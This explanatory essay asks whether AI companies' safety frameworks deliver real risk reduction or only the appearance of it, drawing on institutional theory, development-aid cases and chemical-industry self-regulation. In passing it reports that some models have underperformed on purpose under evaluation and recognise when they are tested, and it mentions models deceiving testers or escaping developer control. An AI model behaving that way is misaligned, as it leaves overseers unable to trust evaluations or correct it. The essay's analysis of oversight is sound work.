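# Are AI safety frameworks at risk of adopting form without function?

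## What AI safety frameworks promise and what could be missing

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable AI models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or escape its developer's control. In most frameworks, the central promise is that if tests show a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will add stronger protections, or hold the model back if it cannot.

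Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first AI safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built such frameworks into their rules.

A company can publish a safety framework and go on as before, so anyone judging the framework has to look at both its form and its function. An institution's form is its documents, offices and procedures, while its function is to find risks, change decisions and prevent harm.

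The same question arises for the people who test AI models. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Companies evaluate their own models, and outside groups evaluate some of them too. METR, a research organisation that specialises in evaluations, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the danger that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' intentions.

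The question of form without function also arises for public bodies. AI safety institutes test advanced models and study their risks but, unlike regulators, usually have no power to enforce rules. Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up institutes, and in February 2025 China launched what it describes as its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, studied the association, there was so little public reporting that the researchers had to start by establishing what the association was and how it came about.

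### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when AI models did little beyond chat, to set rules for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalls making conditional commitments. If a model passed a certain level of skill in biology, for example, stricter measures against misuse and theft would apply. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

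Governments then took up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The UK government published the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text under the same title (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all.

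METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gave the same number in March 2026. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had therefore missed the deadline by most of a year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

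Missing evaluation results are harder to spot than a missing document. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments that included a pledge to assess their models before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) cites a survey of thirteen Chinese developers, only three of which had published any results from risk evaluations.

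Laws requiring frameworks came next. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, a Code of Practice from July 2025 includes a framework among its requirements, and companies may use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its successor, SB 53, as "very light-touch". SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds.

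AI safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in a little over two years, and then into statute, but their content has developed less evenly. By version 3.4 of its policy, listed in METR's index *Published company policies*, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed evidence up to June 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes these documents as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

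### From a danger to a decision

A framework should set out a series of linked steps in which the company names a danger, sets a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards), tests the model, applies the safeguards, decides whether to proceed and reports what it did. Each step produces something an outsider can see, which may or may not serve the step's purpose. The last column of the table draws on METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks.

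| Link | What an outsider can see | What the link is for | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a danger | A list of risks | Staff look for the ways this model could do severe harm | 12 |
| Set a threshold | A description of a dangerous level of ability | Staff can tell when a model reaches it, and something then changes | 9 |
| Test the model | A testing schedule, a table of scores | The company learns what the model can really do | 9 say when they test; 7 aim to draw out the model's full ability |
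| Apply safeguards | A description of filters, monitoring and security | Attempts at misuse or theft fail | 12 against misuse; 11 against theft |
| Decide | A committee, a sign-off, a rule for stopping | A bad result delays, restricts or cancels a model | 9 for stopping deployment; 8 for stopping development |
| Report | A published account of tests and reasons | Outsiders can check the reasoning and object | 12 plan some form of oversight |

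These numbers are counts of passages of text, so they don't measure whether a company would actually stop development. All twelve companies describe protections against misuse and some kind of oversight. Commitments that could prevent a launch are less common, and a third of the companies state no condition for halting development.

The rarest element is a promise of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. The other elements depend on it. If a tester asks a few plain questions and accepts the first refusal, the model will score low even if a patient user with better prompts and some software tools could use it for dangerous work. The model then appears not to have crossed the threshold, so the company has no reason to add safeguards.

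The Seoul commitments require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but even a threshold that is easy to understand can be hard to apply. OpenAI, for example, sets one at the point where a model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic reports that its own thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also already available by the time such studies finish.

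Safety reports have grown long and detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the case for its models' safety into numbered claims, and lists the weaknesses of the argument and the thresholds the company had changed since the previous report. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further in what it asks for. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats a full safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal to work towards.

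### A launch in which nothing changes

Suppose a company called Northfield is about to release a model called Alder. Northfield's framework lists biological weapons as a danger and sets the threshold at "significant help" to a person without training. Three weeks before launch, the safety team gives Alder a multiple-choice biology test, on which it scores 81 per cent, and hires a virologist to question it for two days. Nobody at Northfield had written down what score would amount to significant help, so the team reports no conclusive evidence that Alder has crossed the threshold. The framework calls for "appropriate" safeguards, and Northfield reuses the filter it built for the previous model. By the time a safety committee meets, customers have known the launch date for a month. The committee approves the launch, the minutes record a discussion, and two days later Northfield releases Alder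 with a ninety-page report.

Every step produced a document, but without them Alder would still be released on the same Thursday with the same filter.

That alone does not show that Northfield's framework failed, because a working framework would also have allowed the launch if Alder really cannot help anyone make a weapon. But nobody decided in advance what Northfield would do if the score were 95 per cent or the virologist came back alarmed, so we cannot tell what it would have done. If the framework had required any score above 75 to delay the launch until a new filter passed its own test, the same score of 81 would have delayed it, and an outsider could have checked that Northfield followed the rule.

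Unlike at Northfield, an inconclusive test led to more protection in one real case. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold in its policy, so it switched on stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic itself says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate filters for chemical and biological weapons content, but we can't know whether it would have developed them without the policy.

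### Working, unable or only signalling

Isomorphic mimicry means maintaining legitimacy by copying the forms of successful institutions without performing their function. A government does this when it passes a model anti-corruption law that no official applies, and an AI company would do it by adopting a safety framework that could never affect a release.

However, mimicry is only one reason a framework may change nothing. The people behind it may be trying hard but not yet know how to make it work. There are three cases to distinguish, and much depends on which one applies to an institution.

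An institution works if a bad result would change what happens next. The best evidence that it works is a decision that changed because of one, though a sound institution that has not faced serious danger may have no such example.

The people in an institution can sincerely want to do the job but not yet be able to, because they lack staff, the underlying science, access to the model or authority over the launch. Anthropic's trouble with its biology threshold is an example, if one takes the company at its word. OpenAI's treatment of full safety cases as a distant goal is another.

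An institution may also use its safety framework only as a signal. It publishes the documents to reassure customers, officials and employees, and nobody inside expects them to change a launch. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of a pause gives developers strong incentives to comply superficially. Williams and Freund describe a similar pressure in Anthropic's earlier policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy.

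For years, outsiders may be unable to tell an organisation that is sincerely learning to manage risk from one that publishes a safety framework only to appear responsible. Both publish frameworks and can point to few decisions that changed as a result. But they need nearly opposite remedies. Time, money and better testing methods will help the sincere organisation, while the other will use them to produce longer documents. Treating every weak institution as a fraud is also a mistake, because an organisation that is punished for admitting a gap soon learns to hide it.

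Admitting that the science is young does not settle the question either, because an institution that only wants to look safe has every reason to say the same. Better evidence is whether the institution spends money on closing the gap it admits to, and whether it accepts some disadvantage in the meantime, such as a later launch or a more restricted product. A company may also fall into different cases for different dangers. It could have excellent filters against biological misuse but no idea how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers, so a single grade for the whole framework would be misleading.

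### Why the frameworks' effect is uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the broadest review of the evidence, describes safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, and concludes that their effectiveness is uncertain (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts helped produce the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it.

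Part of the reason is that outsiders have little to examine. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. When a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to validate that judgement. Incident reporting is also too sparse for researchers to tell whether current practices reduce harm. A study of earlier voluntary commitments, the best available precedent, found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

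Safety rules in aviation and nuclear power often include a numerical limit, such as a maximum failure rate. AI companies typically set no such limit, and Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The frameworks' tests are also unreliable guides to what happens after release. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than they could, so a company could follow its framework fully and still get misleading results. The frameworks also concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers, with less emphasis on established harms such as unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images.

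None of this establishes mimicry. Bengio and colleagues report an absence of evidence, which is about as consistent with companies that are sincere but unable to deliver as with cynical ones. A lack of evidence also limits attempts to grade implementation. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) distinguishes publishing a framework from implementing it. Of five companies with a published framework, it rates two as having substantially implemented theirs and one as in progress, and the Institute could not determine the status of the other two. The top rating relies on the companies' own survey answers.

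*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice among its competitors on every point would score 54 per cent. Immature science may well explain why no company gets near 100, but it is a poor excuse for the gap between 18 and 54, because at least one company has already adopted each practice in that gap, if only on paper.

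## Why organisations copy outward forms, and why the copies last

Long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework, sociologists were studying organisations that adopt procedures and barely use them. Until the 1970s, the usual explanation for offices, rules and organisation charts was that they help people coordinate complicated work, so firms that have them do better and other firms copy them. But researchers who watched organisations at work kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers didn't carry out their own decisions, and inspections were too vague to control much.

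Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed a second explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. People share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as that a factory has a safety department and a company has a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether, for example, the safety department makes anyone safer. An organisation with the expected parts gains legitimacy, meaning outsiders accept it as sound and don't question how it runs. Legitimacy brings in money, customers and staff, which helps the organisation survive even if the parts achieve nothing. An organisation without the expected parts looks negligent, and may be held liable in court or charged higher insurance premiums.

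A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Companies also commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The forecasts still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can point to them as proof that they decided prudently.

### When looking right is enough

The harder it is for outsiders to judge what an organisation produces, the more it can rely on legitimacy to survive. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can rule that it is defective. It is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate, so people judge the school by whether its teachers hold certificates and its courses follow the approved plan. Meyer and Rowan consider the output of research departments and government offices similarly hard to judge. They add that an organisation can change in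 this respect. American schools once gave specific training, which outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, but over time came to offer vaguer services judged by certification.

Managers near the school's end have a reason not to check the expected procedures against their results. These procedures often get in the way of the work, and different audiences expect procedures that conflict, so checking them all would mainly produce a public record of failure. Organisations therefore decouple, leaving a gap between their official structure and their daily work. Managers hand tasks to professionals whom nobody supervises closely, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals undertake to treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure. Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies go along with this because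 it is easier to accept a credential than to inspect the work behind it.

Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan describe people who assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and who often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Evidence of decoupling in an AI company would therefore not establish bad faith or bad results.

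*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) attributes the growing similarity of organisations in the same field to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over the organisation, such as a government that passes a law or a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works tend to copy whoever seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same ideas in training and carry them from job to job. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood, and AI safety fits both conditions fairly well.

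The writer Charley Johnson applies this account to AI in *The Responsible AI Cage*. Johnson argues that organisations publish principles, convene advisory boards and hire "responsible AI" staff largely to show that they belong among serious organisations. Johnson describes the evidence that decisions stay the same despite these measures as anecdotal.

### Why mimicry can be the sensible strategy

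Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, applied these ideas to poor countries, where governments and aid agencies had spent decades and billions of dollars on reform, often with little result. They asked how reform could fail so consistently for so long without anyone stopping it.

Pritchett and colleagues give an explanation with three levels. Agents are the people who do the work, from teachers and nurses to their managers. They work in organisations, such as a ministry or a charity, which operate within a wider system of politics, funding and administration. A nurse can just follow the rules, or can find out what a particular patient needs. A ministry can earn legitimacy by doing its job well, or by pointing out that it is built like ministries that do. The choice, they argue, depends mainly on whether the system leaves room to try something new, and whether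 anyone in it can recognise an improvement and will reward it.

Suppose a minister invents a local way of tracking public spending. The minister takes a risk and gets little credit even if it works, because nobody measures the results. A minister who instead adopts a law that international experts call best practice gets credit at once. The ministry's managers learn that following the new rules is safe, and their staff learn it from them. Training the staff or replacing one manager then changes little, because the incentive is set by people above them.

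An organisation benefits from copying others when the resemblance gives it legitimacy and its real performance is hard to observe or goes unrewarded. Pritchett and colleagues illustrate this with three cases.

People were shocked when a 1996 survey of schools in several Indian states, led by the economist Jean Dreze, found that 48 per cent of rural teachers were absent. In 2001 the government launched a national programme that paid for school buildings, more teachers and more training. It got more children into school, and many buildings improved. When the surveyors went back in 2008, teacher absence was still 48 per cent, though Pritchett and colleagues call the second figure very preliminary. A separate nationwide exercise found no systematic improvement in children's reading and arithmetic, though an influx of poorer pupils could have held the average results down.

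Mozambique rewrote its budget laws and installed a modern system for moving public money. On the framework that aid donors use to assess public finances, it scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B for its laws and formal processes, and a C for what officials do in practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have. Still, the gap was only one grade, and money did flow more efficiently than before. The reforms achieved part of their function, though practice lagged behind the formal changes.

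After the violence of the early 2000s, an international mission built a modern courthouse and jail in the Solomon Islands, at a cost of millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates visited infrequently, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Pritchett and colleagues chose these cases because they knew them well, so the cases don't show how common mimicry is. They do suggest how it escapes notice, because anyone who judged the reforms by money spent, laws passed or buildings opened would have reported success in all three countries.

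### Three hundred years to Singapore

In a capability trap, reform appears to continue while the ability to do the work hardly improves. To show how slow improvement can be, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long various countries, at their past pace, would take to become as capable as Singapore.

They use Myanmar as a worked example. They took a World Bank index of government effectiveness for 2008 and rescaled it so that Somalia, at the bottom, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. Myanmar scored 2.5, sixty years after its independence in 1948.

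- Progress since independence: 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 points a year.
- Distance still to go: 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points.
- Time needed at that pace: 7.5 ÷ 0.025 = 300 years.

This straight-line extrapolation assumes that Myanmar will progress at a constant rate, that a point is as hard to gain near the top of the scale as near the bottom, and that Singapore's score will not change. It also assumes that Myanmar had no state capability in 1948. If it started higher, it has gained less than 1.5 points since, and 300 years is an underestimate.

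The result is very sensitive to the score. If Myanmar had scored 3, the same calculation would give 210 years, and a score of 2 would give 480. Other measures in the paper vary even more widely.

| What is measured | Pace taken from | Years for Myanmar to reach Singapore's level |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 1985 onwards | 72 |
| Government effectiveness | Independence | about 300 |
| Decline of public services | Independence | 500 |
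| Efficient use of resources | Independence | 750 |
| Lack of corruption | 1985 onwards | Never, because the score was not improving |

These estimates range from 72 years to never, so they are no use as forecasts. In the same paper's data, the median country did not improve at all on the measures of bureaucratic quality and corruption between 1985 and 2009. This simpler finding is more persuasive and needs no extrapolation.

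### Why the usual remedies leave the trap in place

Mimicry also makes new institutions more likely to fail. Once a ministry looks like Denmark's, people start to give it the tasks that Denmark's ministry handles. Pritchett and colleagues use the term "premature load bearing" for giving an institution work beyond its present ability. Its staff then either fail or pretend to do the work. They lose the chance to learn on tasks they could have managed, and the reform loses its supporters.

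Governments and donors tend to respond to failure in one of four ways, all easy to defend. They may write a better policy, but it will fail too if it asks as much of the same overstretched staff. They may train people, which is nearly always plausible because the staff do lack skills, but training does little in an organisation that is already failing under its workload. They may protect a favoured project by giving it its own staff and money outside the normal system. The project often succeeds, but it uses too many scarce people and too much money to be extended to the whole country. Or they may spend more on the existing plan, arguing that the same laws and organisation chart work in Denmark.

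All four give officials something to report at the end of the year, whether or not the service has improved. A simpler policy that matches what staff can already do might achieve more, but reformers and donors find it professionally unattractive.

A companion paper proposes an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation. The people who run a service start from a failure they recognise, such as absent teachers. They try a small change, check what happened and adjust, and the result may look different from what any other organisation does. An AI company working this way would start with a question such as whether a determined attacker can get past its filter, and would base its framework on what it learned.

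Pritchett and colleagues also have hopes for a form of aid called Cash on Delivery. A donor and a government agree on a target, the government pursues it however it likes, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the result. This removes the reward for copying outward forms. But in Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a review of an earlier paper by the same group, aid researcher Terence Wood argued that leaders of badly governed countries are often too constrained by politics to respond to such an incentive, so the neediest countries would end up with the least aid. Applying the idea to AI would add another difficulty, because payment depends on a result that someone can verify, and a year without a rare catastrophe is very little evidence of safety.

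### Following a policy that doesn't work

In the decoupling Meyer and Rowan describe, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, leaving a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a second kind, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and matters more. Here the organisation follows its rule faithfully, but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell link the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency, which press organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies.

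Northfield, the invented AI company that released its Alder model after an inconclusive biology test, had a gap between means and ends. It ran the tests its framework promised, but the results couldn't show whether Alder would help anyone make a weapon. If the framework had promised a session with a virologist and Northfield had skipped it, the gap would have been between policy and practice.

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its policy will catch a skipped test but could still give Northfield full marks. Bromley and Powell expect this problem to get worse over time, because organisations that monitor activities without knowing whether those activities work develop more complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. A safety report that doubles in length each year could be a sign of this, though it could equally mean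 that the company is learning more.

### How well the theory stands up

Some of the best support comes from studies covered in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research. In one, American companies' share prices rose when they adopted a practice that investors approved of, whether or not they carried it out. This comes close to showing directly that companies can benefit from the form of a practice without its function. In another, companies that adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives late, under pressure from expectations, were less likely to put the plans into effect than early adopters. Decoupling, or adopting a practice without carrying it out, was less common where powerful outsiders cared about the practice and could monitor it. Firms that did not implement a change also proclaimed their commitment to it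 most fervently.

Organisations that look alike may have copied something that works. Pritchett and colleagues accept that if someone invents a cheap way to desalinate water, everyone should copy it quickly. They object to copying institutions whose success depends on thousands of local judgements. The timing of adoption doesn't reveal the motive. An influential early study held that the first organisations to adopt a practice want efficiency and later ones want legitimacy, but a later study in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review found both motives in both groups. Even weak copies may do some good. Wood points out that health and education improved in most of the poorest countries while their governance scores barely changed.

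Promises that start out empty can also become real over time. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that when companies announce social-responsibility ideals they don't yet meet, the announcement can push them to improve. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a similar case in which American employers set up offices to show symbolic compliance with equal-employment law, but the people they hired took the job seriously, and practice changed. Safety researchers hired by an AI company for appearance's sake may also take the job seriously.

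Talk does not always lead to action. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), by the same three authors, calls the move from one to the other precarious because it depends on how other people take up the words. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes how staff can disengage altogether when they keep hearing ideals that contradict what the company does. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report a worse outcome at one company, where a compliance programme that existed mainly on paper helped conceal unsound sales practices until they became too widespread to hide. Whether a hollow policy improves or does harm seems to depend on whether anyone inside the organisation has the authority to act on it and whether anyone outside keeps asking about it.

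The most serious problem with the theory is that people can use it to explain anything. Critics can call a company without a safety framework negligent, accuse a company with one of hiding behind it, and dismiss any improvement to the framework as a more convincing pretence. Academic research has a milder version of this problem. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that few studies test whether organisations in a field become alike, and that researchers disagree about which features should become alike. One study of British public bodies found high similarity when it measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when it measured convergence on a common practice. Anyone who accuses an AI company of mimicry should be able to say in advance what the company could do to prove them wrong.

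It is also hard to tell whether a proven gap between policy and practice was intended. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of the gaps were deliberate, while others emerged because local offices responded without coordination from the centre.

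### Which of the conditions hold for AI

AI developers face pressure to resemble one another, and all three of DiMaggio and Powell's sources of that pressure are easy to find. California law now requires large developers to have a framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example before anyone knew what a good framework would look like. The researchers who write and grade frameworks also belong to a small profession, and many have worked for more than one of the organisations involved. Public bodies face similar pressure, since a government that wants to appear serious about AI can set up a safety institute like Britain's.

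The condition that performance be hard to observe holds for only some of an AI developer's work. Customers find out within days whether a new model writes good code, so in its work on capability the developer is like Meyer and Rowan's carmaker. In its work to prevent catastrophe, it is more like their school. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried, or the model may have been too weak to help. Some safety work falls in between. Outsiders can test a misuse filter by attacking it, so mimicry should be harder to sustain there than in claims about whether a model is deceiving its developers.

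Rewards for good safety work are also mixed. A safety team that finds a serious danger can prevent its company from launching a model, a problem Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier policy. But a company has commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, whatever its framework promises. For reasons of security and intellectual property, Britain's public institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether companies acted on them, so good work there may earn no more public credit than poor work.

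Meyer and Rowan expected outsiders to avoid inspecting organisations, but this fits AI less well. Several groups read the safety frameworks line by line and publish unflattering scores. However, most of what they can inspect is text, which gives companies an incentive to improve the text.

The analogy with poor states fails in several ways, most importantly because AI safety has no proven model to copy. Mozambique copied a budget law that worked in another country. But nobody has yet shown that any AI safety framework prevents catastrophes, so a company that copies Anthropic's is copying an untested proposal. Even a perfectly faithful copy may fail, so the gap between means and ends is the more likely problem, and resemblance to an admired framework is weak evidence either way.

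AI developers are also rich and have many capable staff. Poor states struggle to provide services like schooling partly because these depend on millions of separate encounters between teachers and pupils, which no minister can oversee directly. In contrast, a handful of executives could decide tomorrow to delay a model. When a developer doesn't do something, a lack of administrative ability is rarely a good excuse, although a lack of scientific knowledge may be.

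Regulators and state institutes resemble the struggling ministries more closely. They are young, compete with the companies for staff, and often depend on them for access to the models. Premature load bearing is the greater danger for them, because lawmakers can give a new office duties that would strain an established one. It can also happen inside companies when a release depends on an evaluation team's answer to a question scientists can't yet settle, as happened with Anthropic's biology threshold.

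AI safety frameworks have existed for only three years, which is too short a time to reveal a capability trap. The Myanmar calculation also needs a change before it fits AI. It held Singapore's score fixed while Myanmar slowly approached it, but the skill needed to manage AI risk grows as models become more capable, so a safety institution could improve every year and still fall further behind.

### Safety measures as a way to deflect regulation

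Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a form that fails to reduce risk may still be very effective at influencing future rules. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how the makers of file-sharing software dealt with copyright law. A company can use technology to avoid an existing rule, or it can try to change future rules. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations, and the frameworks built on them, in the second group.

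Yew and Judge describe a loop. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to detect when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary commitments look sufficient. The same companies describe the science of evaluation as young, which makes binding law look premature. They then help pay for academic and government work on that science, which makes the evaluations look even more rigorous. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

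Yew and Judge rely mainly on company statements. When California was considering a stricter bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar case to the US government the year before, urging it to help develop evaluation methods. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its new policy would not alter current uses of Claude, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic wrote the policy for later models.

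In the other statements, companies did argue against detailed law on the grounds that the science is young. The statements don't show that this argument persuaded lawmakers, or that companies wrote their frameworks to oppose such law. The argument may also have been correct, since independent experts agree that evaluation is immature.

Later events only partly fit the claim. The frameworks did not prevent legislation, but they shaped it, since California's statute lets the companies set the thresholds. Meyer and Rowan described the same manoeuvre in 1977, writing that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, as carmakers do when they influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car.

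Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures are ineffective, and their argument doesn't require them to be. Even if a filter stopped every attack, a lobbyist could still cite it as a reason to delay a law. Whether a safeguard works and whether a company uses it to lobby are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

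## What happened to voluntary safety programmes in other industries

Chemical makers, aircraft engineers, oil companies and nuclear operators wrote safety plans decades before AI developers did. Some of these industries have records good enough to test whether the plans changed anything. The best records come from American chemical plants, because the law requires them to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme.

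### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

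The codes listed actions for companies to take but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the first decade the association expelled no company for falling short.

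*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than non-members. It followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories report to the US government. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

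Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox divided the amount of each chemical a factory released by the smallest spill that a company must report to the authorities, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A factory that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 ÷ 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 11. They then estimated normal emissions for a factory of each size and industry, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level. A company counted as improving if its factories' emissions fell relative to those of similar factories from one year to the next.

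Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies. In the simpler of two analyses, they then improved more slowly than non-members. In the other, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

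Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. The association could truthfully have cited a large fall in pollution since the programme began, and only the comparison with non-members shows how little of it the programme can explain. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may even have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

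The models in their study explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Other research on the years 1988 to 2001 is more mixed. One comparison of similar plants estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 per cent, while an analysis of 2,963 plants found that it made accidents less likely. These findings could both be true, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours suffer much of the harm from its emissions. Managers may therefore have used the programme to prevent accidents, which they already wanted to do.

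Large companies with famous names were especially likely to join the programme, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirtier companies were too, and they could hide behind the programme as long as outsiders couldn't tell members apart. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore has a reason to want the programme to succeed, but also a reason to leave the work to others.

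### Adding an outside auditor

Outside verification was the obvious remedy. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the chemical industry answered its critics by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member of Responsible Care had to obtain third-party certification.

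Researchers could now compare how members and non-members changed after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) did this for the emissions of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and also found no statistically significant effect.

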